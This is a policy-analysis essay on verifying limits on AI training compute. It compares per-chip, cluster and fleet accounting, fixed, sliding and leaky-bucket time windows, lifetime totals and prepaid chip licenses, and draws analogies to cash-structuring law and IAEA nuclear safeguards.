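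**Rented capacity.** It makes more sense to count each chip-hour towards whoever decides what the chip does in that hour, and to count unrented hours towards the owner. If a rented chip counted only towards its owner's fleet, a developer that rents everything would have a fleet total of zero, and the cloud provider would have an enormous total that mixes the work of all its customers. Under the chip-hour rule, a fleet is a list of chip-hours rather than chips, and it can change every hour.

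Cloud providers could supply most of the data for this. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that they estimate each customer's total by the hardware method, compare it with the hours they billed, and report it to the US Commerce Department or an accredited auditor twice a year. Because a customer can spread its work over several providers, the paper says that providers would probably need a platform for sharing information. If a customer rents 2,000 H100s from each of five providers for 30 days, each provider sees about 2.1×10^24 FLOP at 40% of peak, while the customer's total is 1.03×10^25.

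Private proofs could reduce how much the providers have to share. If all five use the same g and h for their commitments, the verifier can multiply together the commitments for one customer's chip-hours at every provider, as it would within one fleet. Each provider gives the customer the sum of its readings and the sum of the random numbers used to commit to them, and the customer uses these sums to make a single range proof. No provider learns how much the customer computed elsewhere. The scheme depends on all five recognising the same customer, and Heim and colleagues list reliable customer identification among the unsolved problems.

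They worry less about developers splitting work across providers when the threshold is just above the size of current models. Each new generation of models has typically needed about ten times as much compute, so a developer would have to find more than ten providers with enough capacity and avoid detection at all of them. This argument is reasonable for a threshold like the executive order's 10^26 operations. It is weaker for the limit of 10^24 FLOP proposed by Scher and colleagues, because 1,000 H100s can perform that much in a month, and an order of that size is far more ordinary for a provider.

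Developers with their own data centers have no independent provider keeping records of their usage, and Heim and colleagues warn that a provider and a developer within the same company have reason to cover for each other. They suggest zero-knowledge proofs of compute usage as one possible answer. For this to work, the chip's secure meter has to take the place of the independent provider.

Two or more independent operators can each contribute part of their fleet to the same training run. Each can then truthfully prove that its own total is below B, even though the run exceeds B. Shavit considers this a particular risk between states, because a government could compel several firms to take part. The suggested solution is to monitor all operators together, as one large prover with access to the world's whole stock of chips.

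In Shavit's own system this is possible but takes many inspections. Chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model in their memory, and inspectors examine a random sample of chips. One incriminating chip is enough to expose a run, so inspectors must examine more chips when a smaller share of them took part. To have a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end, they would need to examine 771 chips a year if the operator has 100,000 H100s, but about 77,000 if the stock is ten million. For ten million chips three times as fast as an H100, Shavit estimates 232,000 inspections a year and about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The world now has about twice as many chips as Shavit assumed, which would double the number of inspections if the chips are as fast as in that estimate.

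The same idea fails for a limit on totals. The commitments of every operator in the world are easy to add up, but the sum can't be used to enforce a limit of 10^25 FLOP, because 20.2 million chips would pass it in about 21 minutes if each had the speed of an H100 and ran at 40% of peak. Shavit's inspectors can treat the world as one prover because each fingerprint carries evidence about a particular run, which a meter reading does not. To count a shared run correctly, the operators would have to declare it and add up the chip-hours each contributed, and the verifier would need evidence that they had declared all of them.

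### Matching the unit to the rule

Per-chip claims suit rules about the state of particular hardware, such as keeping certain chips switched off or below a given speed. The verifier can start with the chips it already knows about. Per-chip claims are a poor way to limit the size of a training run unless the rule also limits the number of chips.

Clusters are the natural unit for rules on registration, inspection and maximum speed, which concern what a group of chips could do. Adding up a cluster's meter readings becomes useful when an operator reserves the cluster for one purpose. For example, a rule could give a research cluster a small allowance and leave customer-service clusters to other checks, provided inspectors can confirm that the two kinds of cluster do not work together.

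A prohibition on large amounts of computing is best applied to the whole fleet, with chip-hours assigned to whoever controls them and companies under common control counted together. A fleet limit is the only one of the three that an operator cannot get around by rearranging its own hardware. It works well for operators whose total usage is below the limit or not far above it. A company that serves millions of users will exceed any limit low enough to restrict training, so it would need either verified deductions for its other work or a separate claim about each training run.

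## Should the time window be fixed or sliding?

An operator that cannot get around a fleet limit by moving work between chips can still try moving it in time. Fixed windows such as calendar months make this easy, because the count restarts on a known date. A sliding window removes the restart by applying the limit to every stretch of a given length, but it requires many more inequalities. The rate-and-burst limit, which network engineers have long used, covers stretches of every length, and the prover has to carry only one number from each hour to the next.

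### What fits across a boundary

Suppose a rule allows B in each fixed window of length W. A stretch of time no longer than W can overlap two windows, and each of them may contain B, so the stretch can contain 2B. A stretch of length L overlaps at most ⌈L/W⌉ + 1 windows, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, and therefore

> usage in any stretch of length L ≤ (⌈L/W⌉ + 1) · B

Over a period exactly n windows long, the bound is (n + 1)·B, one allowance more than the rule seems to permit. This hardly matters over five years of monthly limits, but it doubles the limit for a job that takes about a month or less.

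The example fleet's 30-day job stayed within a monthly limit of 10^25 FLOP by starting on the 16th. Placing a job across a boundary like this is called *window-splitting*. With a lower limit of 5×10^24 FLOP per 30-day month, the fleet uses up its allowance in 14.6 days at 40% of peak. A job that runs from the morning of the 16th to the afternoon of the 15th of the next month still reaches 10^25 FLOP, twice the monthly limit, in 29 days, with half in each month. A fleet ten times as large could do the same in three days centered on midnight at the end of the month.

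If the limit covers all the fleet's work, window-splitting requires the fleet to stand idle for the rest of both months. A company with customers to serve can't easily do that, but an operator that uses its fleet only for research can.

Internet services face the same problem when they limit how many requests a client may send. *Designing Scalable Rate Limiting Systems* (2026) describes how a counter that restarts in each window fails to stop bursts at the boundary between windows. The vendor guide *Improve Rate Limiting Accuracy Across Gateway Instances* gives the same factor of two.

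A drafter can keep fixed windows and lower the limit. *Pricing4APIs* (2023) gives the example of a service that must receive at most four requests in any second. With fixed one-second windows, its limit has to be two. By the same reasoning, guaranteeing at most 5×10^24 FLOP in any 30 days requires a monthly limit of 2.5×10^24, which halves the computing a steady operator is allowed. Shorter windows reduce this loss. With a daily limit of one thirtieth of B, any 30-day stretch overlaps at most 31 days, so its total can exceed B by at most 3.3%. But that daily limit, 1.67×10^23 FLOP, is less than half of what the example fleet normally does in a day, so the operator could never run the whole fleet at its usual speed for a full day.

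Some definitions of a sliding window don't solve the problem either. *Pricing4APIs* describes a window that opens at the first request and closes one second later. If the next window opens only at the first request after that, a client limited to four requests per window can send one request, wait, send three just before the window closes, and send four more just after. That makes seven requests within a few hundredths of a second. A compute rule therefore has to apply to every 30-day period, not just to 30 days from first use.

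### Making window-splitting an offense

US cash-reporting law takes a different approach. Banks must report a person's cash deposits or withdrawals if they total more than $10,000 in one business day. Under eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, from the online edition of the federal regulations, a bank adds up transactions at all its domestic branches and counts weekend deposits as Monday's. In the terms of a compute limit, the rule covers the whole fleet but uses a fixed window of one day. (The threshold may soon rise. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reports that the Treasury is considering higher ones.)

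A customer can deposit $9,900 on each of several days without triggering the report. FinCEN's *Suspicious Activity Reporting (Structuring)* (2005), a ruling from the Treasury's financial crimes office, confirms that the bank does not add up deposits from different days. But if the customer chose the amounts to avoid the report, the deposits count as *structuring*, which is itself illegal. The definition quoted by the FFIEC, a council of US bank regulators, covers transactions of any amount, at one or more institutions and "on one or more days", if their purpose is evasion. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases, according to FindLaw's *§ 5324. Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*.

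The offense can be enforced only because somebody compares transactions across days. FinCEN requires banks to have systems that detect such patterns, and to report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more. The verifier of a private proof learns only that two monthly totals were below B, so it cannot see a pattern and, as with regrouped clusters, has no evidence of the operator's reasons. A treaty or statute could still prohibit window-splitting, and this might deter a company whose staff could testify against it, but an inspector would have to open the records to enforce the prohibition.

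For other businesses, US law uses a longer window. A car dealer, for example, must add up related cash payments over 12 months under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 1010.330 Reports relating to currency in excess of $10,000* (2013). Splitting a payment to avoid a report therefore takes longer, but the rule depends on knowing which payments are related, and chip readings don't show which computations are related.

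### The sliding window as a difference of running totals

Sliding windows make the operator's purpose irrelevant. Let S(t) be the fleet's running total after t hours, that is, the sum of all readings up to and including hour t. The usage in the m hours that end at t is then S(t) − S(t−m), and the limit becomes

> S(t) − S(t−m) ≤ B for every t ≥ m

For a 30-day window and hourly readings, m is 720. The job that began on the 16th now fails because one of these windows contains all of it.

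Each inequality needs the same kind of proof as a monthly total. When the window moves forward by an hour, the verifier multiplies the newest hour's commitment into its product and divides out the oldest, so it doesn't have to recompute the product from all 720 hours.

The main drawback of a sliding window is the number of range proofs it requires. A 720-hour window fits into a year of 8,760 hours in 8,760 − 720 + 1 = 8,041 positions, compared with 12 calendar months for a fixed window. Another 719 windows begin in the previous year and end in this one. If each year's proof left those out, the operator could evade the rule by splitting a job across the new year. A rule that runs for several years therefore needs 8,760 range proofs each year, one for every hour.

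Checking only some windows risks missing a violation. *Sliding-Window Quotas in Apache Hadoop YARN* (Zhao, 2026) studies YARN, software that shares a computer cluster's capacity among its users. YARN limits each user's average allocation over a sliding window, but it checks the running totals only at sampled moments. In one example, a user has 40 units of memory for 12 hours and then requests 20 units for the next 24. The first 24 hours would contain 12 × 40 + 12 × 20 = 720 unit-hours, which is more than the quota of 600. YARN accepts the request because it checks only at hours 12 and 36, and the 24 hours before each contain only 480 unit-hours.

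Zhao replayed requests from two public logs of computing jobs and found that the sampled check and an exact one disagreed on up to 13.3% of them. In one replay, the sampled check let usage reach 44.6% above the quota. It also rejected some requests that fit within the quota. In one test, a request failed at first but passed after the user asked for more, because the extra demand created a new sampling point. If a compute statement had this flaw, an operator could become compliant by computing more.

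An approximate sliding window can work well when nobody is trying to exploit it. In *How we built rate limiting capable of scaling to millions of domains*, Desgats describes how the internet company Cloudflare keeps only two counters per client, one for the current minute and one for the previous minute. If a client sent 42 requests in the previous minute and 18 in the first 15 seconds of this one, the estimate for the last 60 seconds is 42 × 0.75 + 18 = 49.5. The formula assumes that the client spread the earlier requests evenly. It wrongly allowed or blocked only 0.003% of 400 million requests.

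An operator that knows the formula can exceed the limit by much more than those clients did. It performs B at the very end of one window and then works steadily at a rate of B per window. The new usage grows as fast as the old usage's weight falls, so the estimate stays at exactly B. By the end of the second window, the operator has performed nearly 2B in a stretch of length W. Cloudflare's error rate describes ordinary web traffic, so it is not evidence that the estimate would be accurate for a prover that plans its work around the rule.

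### What an hourly meter leaves open

Even the full set of hourly inequalities covers only windows that start on the hour. If a 720-hour stretch starts at 12:20, the window that starts at 12:00 contains all of it except the last 20 minutes. That window's total is at most B, so the stretch can exceed B by no more than the fleet can compute in 20 minutes. For any starting time, the uncovered part is shorter than one meter interval, so the excess is less than one interval's full capacity.

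Comparing the stretch with the closest hourly window halves the bound. For example, a stretch that starts at 12:50 is closest to the window that starts at 13:00, which leaves out only the stretch's first ten minutes. The closest window never leaves out more than half an hour. At full speed, the example fleet does 1.8×10^22 FLOP in half an hour, or 0.36% of the limit of 5×10^24. A drafter who needs B to hold for every stretch can subtract this amount from the proved limit.

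Daily readings would reduce the number of windows within a year from 8,041 to 336, but the possible excess would grow to half a day of computing at full speed, which is 4.3×10^23 FLOP or 8.5% of the limit. An operator can reach these bounds only by changing speed within a meter interval. Zhao proves that as the window slides, its total changes linearly until either edge reaches a change of speed, so the total reaches its maximum when an edge is at one of these changes. Hourly checks are therefore exact if the fleet changes speed only on the hour.

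### Limiting every length of time at once

A sliding window has one length, and its limit says nothing special about what happens within it. The fleet may do all 5×10^24 FLOP in the first two weeks or, if it is large enough, in one day. In the 1980s, network engineers needed a finer description of bursts in order to guarantee delays. Cruz (1987), in *A Calculus for Network Delay*, bounded the data in any interval by an amount that depends on the interval's length. The simplest bound of this kind has a burst allowance σ and a steady rate ρ:

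> usage in any n consecutive hours ≤ σ + ρ · n

Engineers picture it as a leaky bucket. Every operation pours into the bucket, the bucket leaks ρ per hour, and its contents must never exceed σ. The level q starts at zero and changes each hour according to the reading c(t):

> q(t) = max(0, q(t−1) + c(t) − ρ)

The limit holds for every stretch exactly when q(t) never exceeds σ. Let E(s,t) = S(t) − S(s) − ρ·(t−s) be the amount by which usage between hours s and t exceeded the steady rate. We can show by induction that q(t) equals the largest E(s,t) over all starting points s from 0 to t. At t = 0 both are zero. Each new hour adds c(t) − ρ to E for every earlier starting point, so the largest of them becomes q(t−1) + c(t) − ρ. The hour also adds the starting point s = t, for which E is zero. The formula for q(t) takes the larger of these two values. So q(t) ≤ σ at every hour exactly when every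 E(s,t) is at most σ, which is the limit.

A year of hourly readings contains about 38 million stretches of different lengths and starting points, and checking q once an hour covers them all.

To compare this limit with the monthly ones, let σ be 2×10^24 FLOP and ρ be 10^23 FLOP a day. The limit then allows at most 2×10^24 + 30 × 10^23 = 5×10^24 FLOP in any 30 days. The table shows the example fleet over seven weeks, in units of 10^23 FLOP. The bucket holds 20 units and leaks 7 a week, and the fleet works at a constant speed within each week.

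| Week | Usage | Level before + usage − 7 | Level q | At most 20? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: usual speed | 23.9 | 16.9 | 16.9 | yes |
| 2: idle | 0 | 9.9 | 9.9 | yes |
| 3: steady rate | 7 | 9.9 | 9.9 | yes |
| 4: idle | 0 | 2.9 | 2.9 | yes |
| 5: idle | 0 | −4.1 | 0 | yes |
| 6: usual speed | 23.9 | 16.9 | 16.9 | yes |
| 7: usual speed | 23.9 | 33.8 | 33.8 | no |

In week 5 the level stops at zero, so an operator cannot save up more than one full burst by staying idle. In weeks 6 and 7 the fleet uses 47.8 units, while the limit for two weeks is 20 + 14 = 34. The difference, 13.8, is how far q exceeds 20. A sliding 30-day limit of 5×10^24 would have allowed all seven weeks, because the busiest 30 days total just under 50 units.

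σ needs to be chosen carefully because the natural-looking bucket, which holds B and leaks B per window, allows σ + ρ·m = 2B in one window. The fixed window has the same problem.

### Carrying one number forward

The level q suits a *recursive proof*, in which each new proof also shows that the previous proof was valid. The verifier then needs to check only the latest proof, however long the history. Each hour's step computes the new level from the old level and the new reading, so the prover has to carry forward only one committed number. A sliding window also needs the reading that has just dropped out, so the prover has to carry 720 hours of readings or a commitment to them, which is manageable but makes each step more complicated. Internet rate limiters also benefit from storing little data. *There is an IETF draft that aims to standardize RateLimit header* (2026) notes that one algorithm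 equivalent to the leaky bucket needs only a timestamp for each client.

The prover doesn't even have to show that it computed the maximum correctly. It can commit to a level for each hour and prove three inequalities:

> q(t) ≥ 0
> q(t) ≥ q(t−1) + c(t) − ρ
> q(t) ≤ σ

Summing the middle inequality over all hours from s to t gives E(s,t) ≤ q(t) − q(s), and the other two ensure that this difference is at most σ. An operator that committed to too high a level would only reduce its own allowance. The advantage of this method is its small state. Without recursion, it takes 26,280 inequalities a year, three times as many as the sliding window.

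The level must carry over from one reporting period to the next. If it restarted at zero every January, the operator could use up one burst allowance in late December and another a few days later.

### Honest operators with uneven demand

Suppose an honest operator's customers need 10^23 FLOP a day from the example fleet. The operator occasionally wants to run the fleet at its usual 40% of peak, which is 3.4×10^23 FLOP a day including the customers' work. The limits are the same as above: 5×10^24 FLOP per fixed month or per sliding 30 days, or σ = 2×10^24 FLOP with ρ = 10^23 FLOP a day.

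| | Fixed month | Sliding 30 days | Rate-and-burst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most FLOP in any 30 days | 10^25 | 5×10^24 | 5×10^24 |
| Highest constant use per day | 1.67×10^23 | 1.67×10^23 | 10^23 |
| Longest burst for this operator | 8.3 days, or 16.5 across a boundary | 8.3 days | 8.3 days |
| Earliest next full burst | next month | 30 days after the last one began | only after use falls below ρ |
| Inequalities per year | 12 | 8,760 | 26,280 |

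With fixed months, whether this operator passes depends arbitrarily on when its burst starts. A two-week burst passes if it begins a week before the end of the month, because each month then contains about 4.7×10^24 FLOP, but fails if it begins on the 5th. An operator that uses up its monthly allowance early must also stop all computing, including serving customers. Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes a similar interruption for users of the company's AI models. Once a customer reaches its monthly spending cap, its access pauses until the first day of the next month unless it obtains a higher limit.

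With a sliding window the date doesn't matter, but each burst affects the schedule for the next 30 days, because the allowance returns only as the old usage drops out. Under one tight quota in Zhao's replays, the exact check refused 842 of 1,200 requests, 136 of which would have fitted if they had started up to four hours later. In some replays, though, delaying jobs reduced the number accepted, because the delayed jobs took capacity that later ones needed. A training run that lasts weeks is harder to fit in than these jobs were.

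The rate-and-burst limit is harshest on this operator because its everyday work equals ρ. After one burst the bucket stays full, and the operator can never burst again unless it turns customers away. To prevent this, the drafter has to set ρ above the everyday load. With ρ at 1.4×10^23 FLOP a day and σ reduced to 8×10^23 to keep the same 30-day total, the operator can burst for four days and then needs 20 days to recover. Desgats praises the leaky bucket for accommodating irregular legitimate traffic, but also reports that its two parameters are not always easy to tune. Tuning would be even harder for a regulator that sets one pair for a whole industry, because a pair that suits a service with steady customer demand may be useless to a laboratory that trains a model twice a year.

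Internet services often combine several limits. Anthropic has both a monthly cap and a continuously refilled allowance. *RateLimit header fields for HTTP* (Polli, Martinez and Miller, 2026) gives an example with limits of 100 requests per minute and 1,000 per day. *General Characterization Parameters for Integrated Service Network Elements* (Shenker and Wroclawski, 1997) adds a peak rate to the burst size and average rate. Each extra limit adds inequalities to a compute proof but requires no new readings.

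For a rule meant to cap compute at B in any 30 days, the sliding window is the best default, because it guarantees exactly that and leaves a steady operator its full allowance. The rate-and-burst limit has a stricter long-run rate, which is justified when the rule should also restrain short bursts or when the proof has to be recursive. Fixed windows are adequate if the drafter can accept 2B in a short time, or if the fleet is too slow to reach 2B in that time. At 40% of peak, the example fleet cannot exceed 1.03×10^25 FLOP in any 30 days, so under a monthly limit of 10^25 it would gain only 3% by splitting a job across two windows, though it would gain more if it ran above 40% of peak.

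## How long must the window be, and would a lifetime total do better?

A sliding window stops an operator from splitting a burst of work across the end of a month to stay under the limit, but it doesn't stop an operator that works slowly. If the limit allows B in any period of length W, a fleet can average B/W indefinitely and eventually reach any total. *Pacing* means spreading a large computation out so that no window exceeds its limit. To choose the window's length, the drafter therefore has to estimate how long a developer would keep one training run going.

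### Slowing down to stay within the limit

Suppose the limit is 5×10^24 FLOP in any 30 days. The example fleet of 10,000 H100s can run at 1.67×10^23 FLOP a day, just under half its usual speed, and use exactly its allowance in every 30-day period. After 60 days it has performed 10^25 FLOP, and every hourly proof has been accurate. The training needs the same number of operations at either speed, so the operator gets the same model in about twice the time.

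The rate-and-burst limit has the same gap. With a burst allowance of 2×10^24 FLOP and a steady rate of 10^23 a day, it allows 10^25 FLOP in 80 days.

Lowering the limit only makes the run take longer. At 10^24 FLOP per 30 days, a paced run reaches 10^25 FLOP after 300 days. A windowed limit on a fleet sets a minimum duration for a run of a given size, not a maximum size. That may be enough if no developer would want a run that long.

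### How long a run can usefully last

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, published by the research organisation Epoch AI, argue that very long runs defeat themselves. A developer wants the best possible model by a deadline T and has to choose a starting time S. Starting early leaves more time for training, but starting later means better chips for the same money. If the computing power that a dollar buys grows exponentially at a rate g_H per year, and p is its present level, the developer gets

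> FLOP per dollar = p · e^(g_H·S) · (T − S)

Setting the derivative with respect to S to zero gives g_H · (T − S) = 1, so the best run lasts 1/g_H years. Waiting one more day slightly raises the speed of the whole run but shortens it by a day. In a run longer than 1/g_H years, the gain exceeds the loss, so the developer should have started later.

Better algorithms and growing budgets reward waiting in the same way, so their growth rates g_S and g_I add to that of the hardware:

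> longest useful run = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

The rates in this formula are natural logarithms of yearly growth factors, not percentages. Rahman applies it to two cases. At current growth, chips offer 1.37 times as much computing per dollar each year, algorithms become 3 times as efficient, and spending on frontier training grows 3.5-fold:

> ln 1.37 + ln 3 + ln 3.5 = 0.315 + 1.099 + 1.253 ≈ 2.67
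> 1/2.67 ≈ 0.375 years ≈ 4.5 months, or 137 days

The other case assumes that the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues is in force. The treaty is meant to stop progress in chips and algorithms completely, but Rahman assumes that it would only slow it, to 6% a year for hardware and 50% for algorithms, with budgets growing by 3%:

> ln 1.06 + ln 1.5 + ln 1.03 = 0.058 + 0.405 + 0.030 = 0.493
> 1/0.493 ≈ 2.03 years, or 740 days

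A drafter who put the percentages straight into the formula would get 75 days instead of 137 for the first case, and then set the limit too high.

The two results show that the more a treaty succeeds in slowing progress, the less a developer loses by training slowly, and so the more attractive pacing becomes.

### From run length to monthly allowance

Let H be the size of the smallest run that the rule is meant to prevent, and D the longest time such a run could usefully take. A stretch of D days fits inside ⌈D/W⌉ consecutive windows, each containing at most B. The fleet's total over those days therefore stays within H if

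> B ≤ H / ⌈D/W⌉

With fixed windows the divisor has to be one larger.

For H = 10^25 FLOP and sliding windows of 30 days, a useful duration of 137 days takes five windows to cover, so the allowance is 2×10^24 FLOP, which the example fleet uses up in about six days. A duration of 740 days takes 25 windows, which reduces the allowance to 4×10^23 FLOP, or just over one day of the fleet's usual work.

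These allowances are only as reliable as the estimates of D, and there are good reasons to think both estimates are too short. The formula assumes a developer limited by money. Under a binding compute limit, the developer is limited by permitted FLOP, which neither faster chips nor a bigger budget can increase. Waiting then helps only because better algorithms get more out of each operation. The hardware and budget terms drop out of the formula, and the longest useful run becomes 1/g_S, which is 332 days at the current rate of algorithmic progress and about 900 days under the treaty.

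Even without a compute limit, the budget term is questionable. Epoch AI's updated estimate leaves it out because developers can add newly bought chips to a run that is already under way. The updated estimate is 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

| Assumption | Longest useful run D | Windows of 30 days | Allowance per window | Example fleet at usual speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman, current growth | 137 days | 5 | 2×10^24 FLOP | 5.9 days |
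| Epoch AI's update | 262 days | 9 | 1.1×10^24 FLOP | 3.3 days |
| Limit sets the pace, current growth | 332 days | 12 | 8.3×10^23 FLOP | 2.4 days |
| Rahman, under a treaty | 740 days | 25 | 4×10^23 FLOP | 1.2 days |
| Limit sets the pace, under a treaty | 900 days | 31 | 3.2×10^23 FLOP | 0.9 days |

Even 1/g_S assumes that the developer keeps the same algorithm from start to finish. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *The longest training run* points out that developers routinely save their progress and can resume with an improved training method. If they can adopt every improvement this way, waiting gains them nothing and the formula sets no upper limit on the length of a run.

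The post *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”* found that past runs fit all of the model's upper bounds except the shortest, but that the data do not support the model's account of how developers choose a run's length. According to Epoch AI, training times for the largest language models have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and would reach nine months in around 2027 if the trend continued.

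An operator that breaks a treaty must also consider the risk of being caught. Rahman notes that a longer run gives whistleblowers and intelligence agencies more time to discover it, while a shorter run needs more chips and sites, which are easier to notice. Rahman expects some evaders, including those training the most capable models, to choose long runs.

The formula also measures usefulness against competitors who start later with better technology. If every competitor is under the same limit, a slow run may still produce one of the best models available. If H is the point at which a model becomes dangerous, a model above H is dangerous even when better ones exist. D is therefore partly a policy choice about how much delay is enough, and a cautious drafter would use the longer figures in the table.

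### What the rule costs an honest operator

An allowance of 2×10^24 FLOP per 30 days is enough to keep about 1,950 of the example fleet's 10,000 chips running at their usual 40% of peak. At 4×10^23 FLOP, it is enough for only 390. The limit applies whatever the chips are doing, so even an operator that only answers customers' questions would have to switch off most of its fleet.

A longer window restricts the operator less. The verifier wants to rule out more than H in any D days, which is exactly what the statement guarantees when W = D and B = H. With a 137-day window and a limit of 10^25 FLOP, the example fleet can run at its usual speed for 29 days straight and then sit idle for 108. With the 30-day window, it has to stop after six days each time. The permitted average also rises slightly, from 6.7×10^22 to 7.3×10^22 FLOP a day, because the rule no longer rounds 137/30 up to five. The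 operator still makes one range proof an hour but has to keep 3,288 hours of readings instead of 720.

The short window's one advantage is that a fast run breaks the limit early. A large fleet that starts a forbidden run at full speed can no longer prove compliance once it passes 2×10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the way through. With the 137-day window, it can prove compliance until it passes 10^25 FLOP, when the forbidden model may already exist.

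No window length helps an operator whose everyday work exceeds H/D. At 40% of peak performance, about 2,100 H100s reach 10^25 FLOP in 137 days, and about 400 reach it in 740 days. Large AI companies have far more chips than either figure, so they would again need verified deductions or a separate claim about training.

### A total that never restarts

If the window grows without end, the limit becomes a *lifetime total*, which covers everything the fleet has computed since its counters started:

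> S(t) ≤ B for every t

A claim about the lifetime total has no window boundary to exploit, and an operator can't evade it by spreading work out, because slow work adds as much to the total as fast work. It is also simple to prove, because the operator carries forward only one committed number, the running total. If no reading is ever negative, the total never falls, so a proof for the latest hour covers all earlier hours too.

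A lifetime total may be the best claim for a small operator. A university with 50 H100s running at 40% of peak would need 16 years to reach 10^25 FLOP, and it would probably replace the chips before then. Every year, it could prove that it had never done enough computing for a forbidden run, without revealing when or how it used its machines.

Larger operators eventually exceed any fixed lifetime limit through honest use. The example fleet uses 10^25 FLOP in 29 days and about 6.2×10^26 in five years of ordinary service. A lifetime limit high enough to allow that service would also be high enough to allow 62 forbidden runs.

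An obvious remedy, an allowance that grows with time, such as ρ per day, lets an operator save up what it does not use. Suppose the allowance grows by 10^23 FLOP a day and the fleet's customers need half of that. After 200 days the operator has saved 10^25 FLOP. It can then turn its customers away and run the whole fleet at its usual speed for 41 days, doing 1.4×10^25 FLOP of training without exceeding its lifetime allowance.

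To prevent this, unused allowance has to expire, for example through a maximum balance. The claim then becomes the rate-and-burst limit again, whose leaky bucket stops at zero for the same reason. To rule out a run of size H over D days, the burst σ and the daily rate ρ must satisfy σ + ρ·D ≤ H.

### Prepaid licenses

An authority can decide each increase in the allowance itself instead of letting it grow by a formula. *Offline licensing* works this way, since a chip stops working unless it holds a valid license for a set amount of computing. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version that manufacturers might be able to add to existing chips through new firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip.

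A license in this design is a small file, signed by the regulator, that grants one chip a number of clock cycles. The chip checks the signature and confirms that the license carries the chip's identity number and is newer than any the chip has already used. It then adds the cycles to its allowance, counts down as it works, and halts at zero. Petrie's example grants 10^15 cycles, which would last an H100 a little over six days at about 1.8 billion cycles a second.

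For the verifier, a series of licenses works like a lifetime limit granted a little at a time, because the chip cannot have computed more than the total its licenses allow. The authority knows that total without seeing any readings. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* calls the mechanism a pause button, because governments can stop work on chips already sold by declining to renew their licenses. O'Gara and colleagues mention a milder version in which an unlicensed chip keeps running at reduced capacity.

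Like other per-chip limits, licenses don't by themselves limit a fleet's total compute. A license for 10^21 FLOP would last one H100 about 29 days at 40% of peak. If every chip in the example fleet receives one, the operator may use 10^25 FLOP in total, enough for the forbidden run. The authority has to add up each operator's licenses before issuing more, and still has to decide whether the operator's purpose justifies them.

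Operators could also stockpile licenses and use them after the authority has called a pause. In the example fleet, one unused license per chip would be enough for another 10^25 FLOP. Petrie suggests that regulators issue new licenses only after the chips confirm that the old ones are used up.

### Sold, repaired and reset chips

A lifetime total has to stay accurate through everything that happens to a chip, including a sale. Suppose the fleet's total is the sum of the counters on the chips it currently owns. The operator can then run its 10,000 chips for 29 days, sell them and buy unused ones, and its total drops from 10^25 FLOP to zero. The buyer's total rises by 10^25 FLOP, even though the buyer did none of that computing.

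The rule for rented chips also works for chips that are sold, because it counts each chip-hour towards whoever controlled the chip at the time. With hourly readings, the seller's commitments stay in the seller's total, and the buyer starts adding with the first hour after the sale. If the chip reported only a running total, the buyer would have to subtract the value at the time of sale, so it couldn't prove its own total without knowing how much the seller had computed.

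Repairs raise the same problem more often. Rahman cites Meta's report of 419 hardware failures in 54 days on the 16,384 H100s that trained Llama 3.1 405B, or one per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, the example fleet would have about five failures a day. Most may not require a new chip, but replacements are common enough that a verifier can't treat each one as suspicious. A chip that has worked for a year at 40% of peak has performed about 1.2×10^22 FLOP. If the operator replaces 800 such chips and drops their readings, the total omits about 10^25 FLOP. The total therefore has to include retired chips' commitments.

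Resets are dangerous for a counter that records past use, because going back to zero erases the history. A counter that records the remaining allowance is safer, because a reset to zero only takes computing away from the operator. Petrie's firmware design uses the second kind, so a chip that loses power also loses whatever was left of its current license.

The chip must still record which licenses it has used, or the owner could load the same one again after every restart. Petrie estimates that current chips may have only tens or hundreds of free bits of tamper-resistant memory for this, and the chip can write each bit only once. If the chip can record 100 licenses over five years, each has to last about 18 days, so an authority that wanted to stop the chip might have to wait that long.

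A later design doesn't need such memory. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes putting thousands of small circuits in each chip, all of which need authorization before the chip will work properly. Each circuit generates a random number, and a license is valid only for that number, so an old license is useless after a restart. But the operator then needs a new license every time the power fails.

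### Slow and fast diversion in nuclear safeguards

Nuclear inspectors have long had to deal with both sudden and gradual evasion. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. It measures diversion against the *significant quantity*, roughly the amount that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive, which is 8 kg for plutonium. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary distinguishes *abrupt diversion*, which removes a significant quantity in one action, from *protracted diversion*, which removes it in small amounts between two stocktakings. Stocktakings are usually a year apart, according to FDD (2017), a US policy institute.

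The IAEA sets separate goals for detecting abrupt and protracted diversion. A 1980 paper in its *Bulletin* gives the goals for reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. Inspectors aimed for a 95% chance of detecting the protracted diversion of one significant quantity a year, and a high chance of detecting an abrupt diversion within one to three weeks. The shorter deadline reflects the agency's estimate that turning plutonium compounds into weapon components would also take one to three weeks.

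A compute limit can also set the window length separately from the interval between proofs. The window length determines how slow a run the limit can catch, and the interval determines how soon the verifier learns of a fast one. A fleet ten times as large as the example fleet can perform 10^25 FLOP in three days. If it proves compliance once a month, the verifier may learn of the violation almost four weeks after the run has ended. With daily proofs, the delay is at most a day, even if the window is two years long. A long window with frequent proofs therefore catches both slow and fast runs, and it leaves honest operators more freedom than a short window with a small allowance.

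How soon a breach must be detected depends on what a developer could do with the finished model. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China on declaring large training runs. The two sides decide in advance what counts as a significant breach, much as the IAEA set its 8 kg threshold.

Pacing is a problem for nuclear accounting too. *Data: Japan's Separated Plutonium Inventory*, from CNIC, a Japanese group critical of nuclear power, notes that the plutonium missing from a plant's accounts may stay below one significant quantity every year and still exceed it over several years. The IAEA calls the running sum *cumulative material unaccounted for*. It is the nuclear counterpart of a lifetime total.

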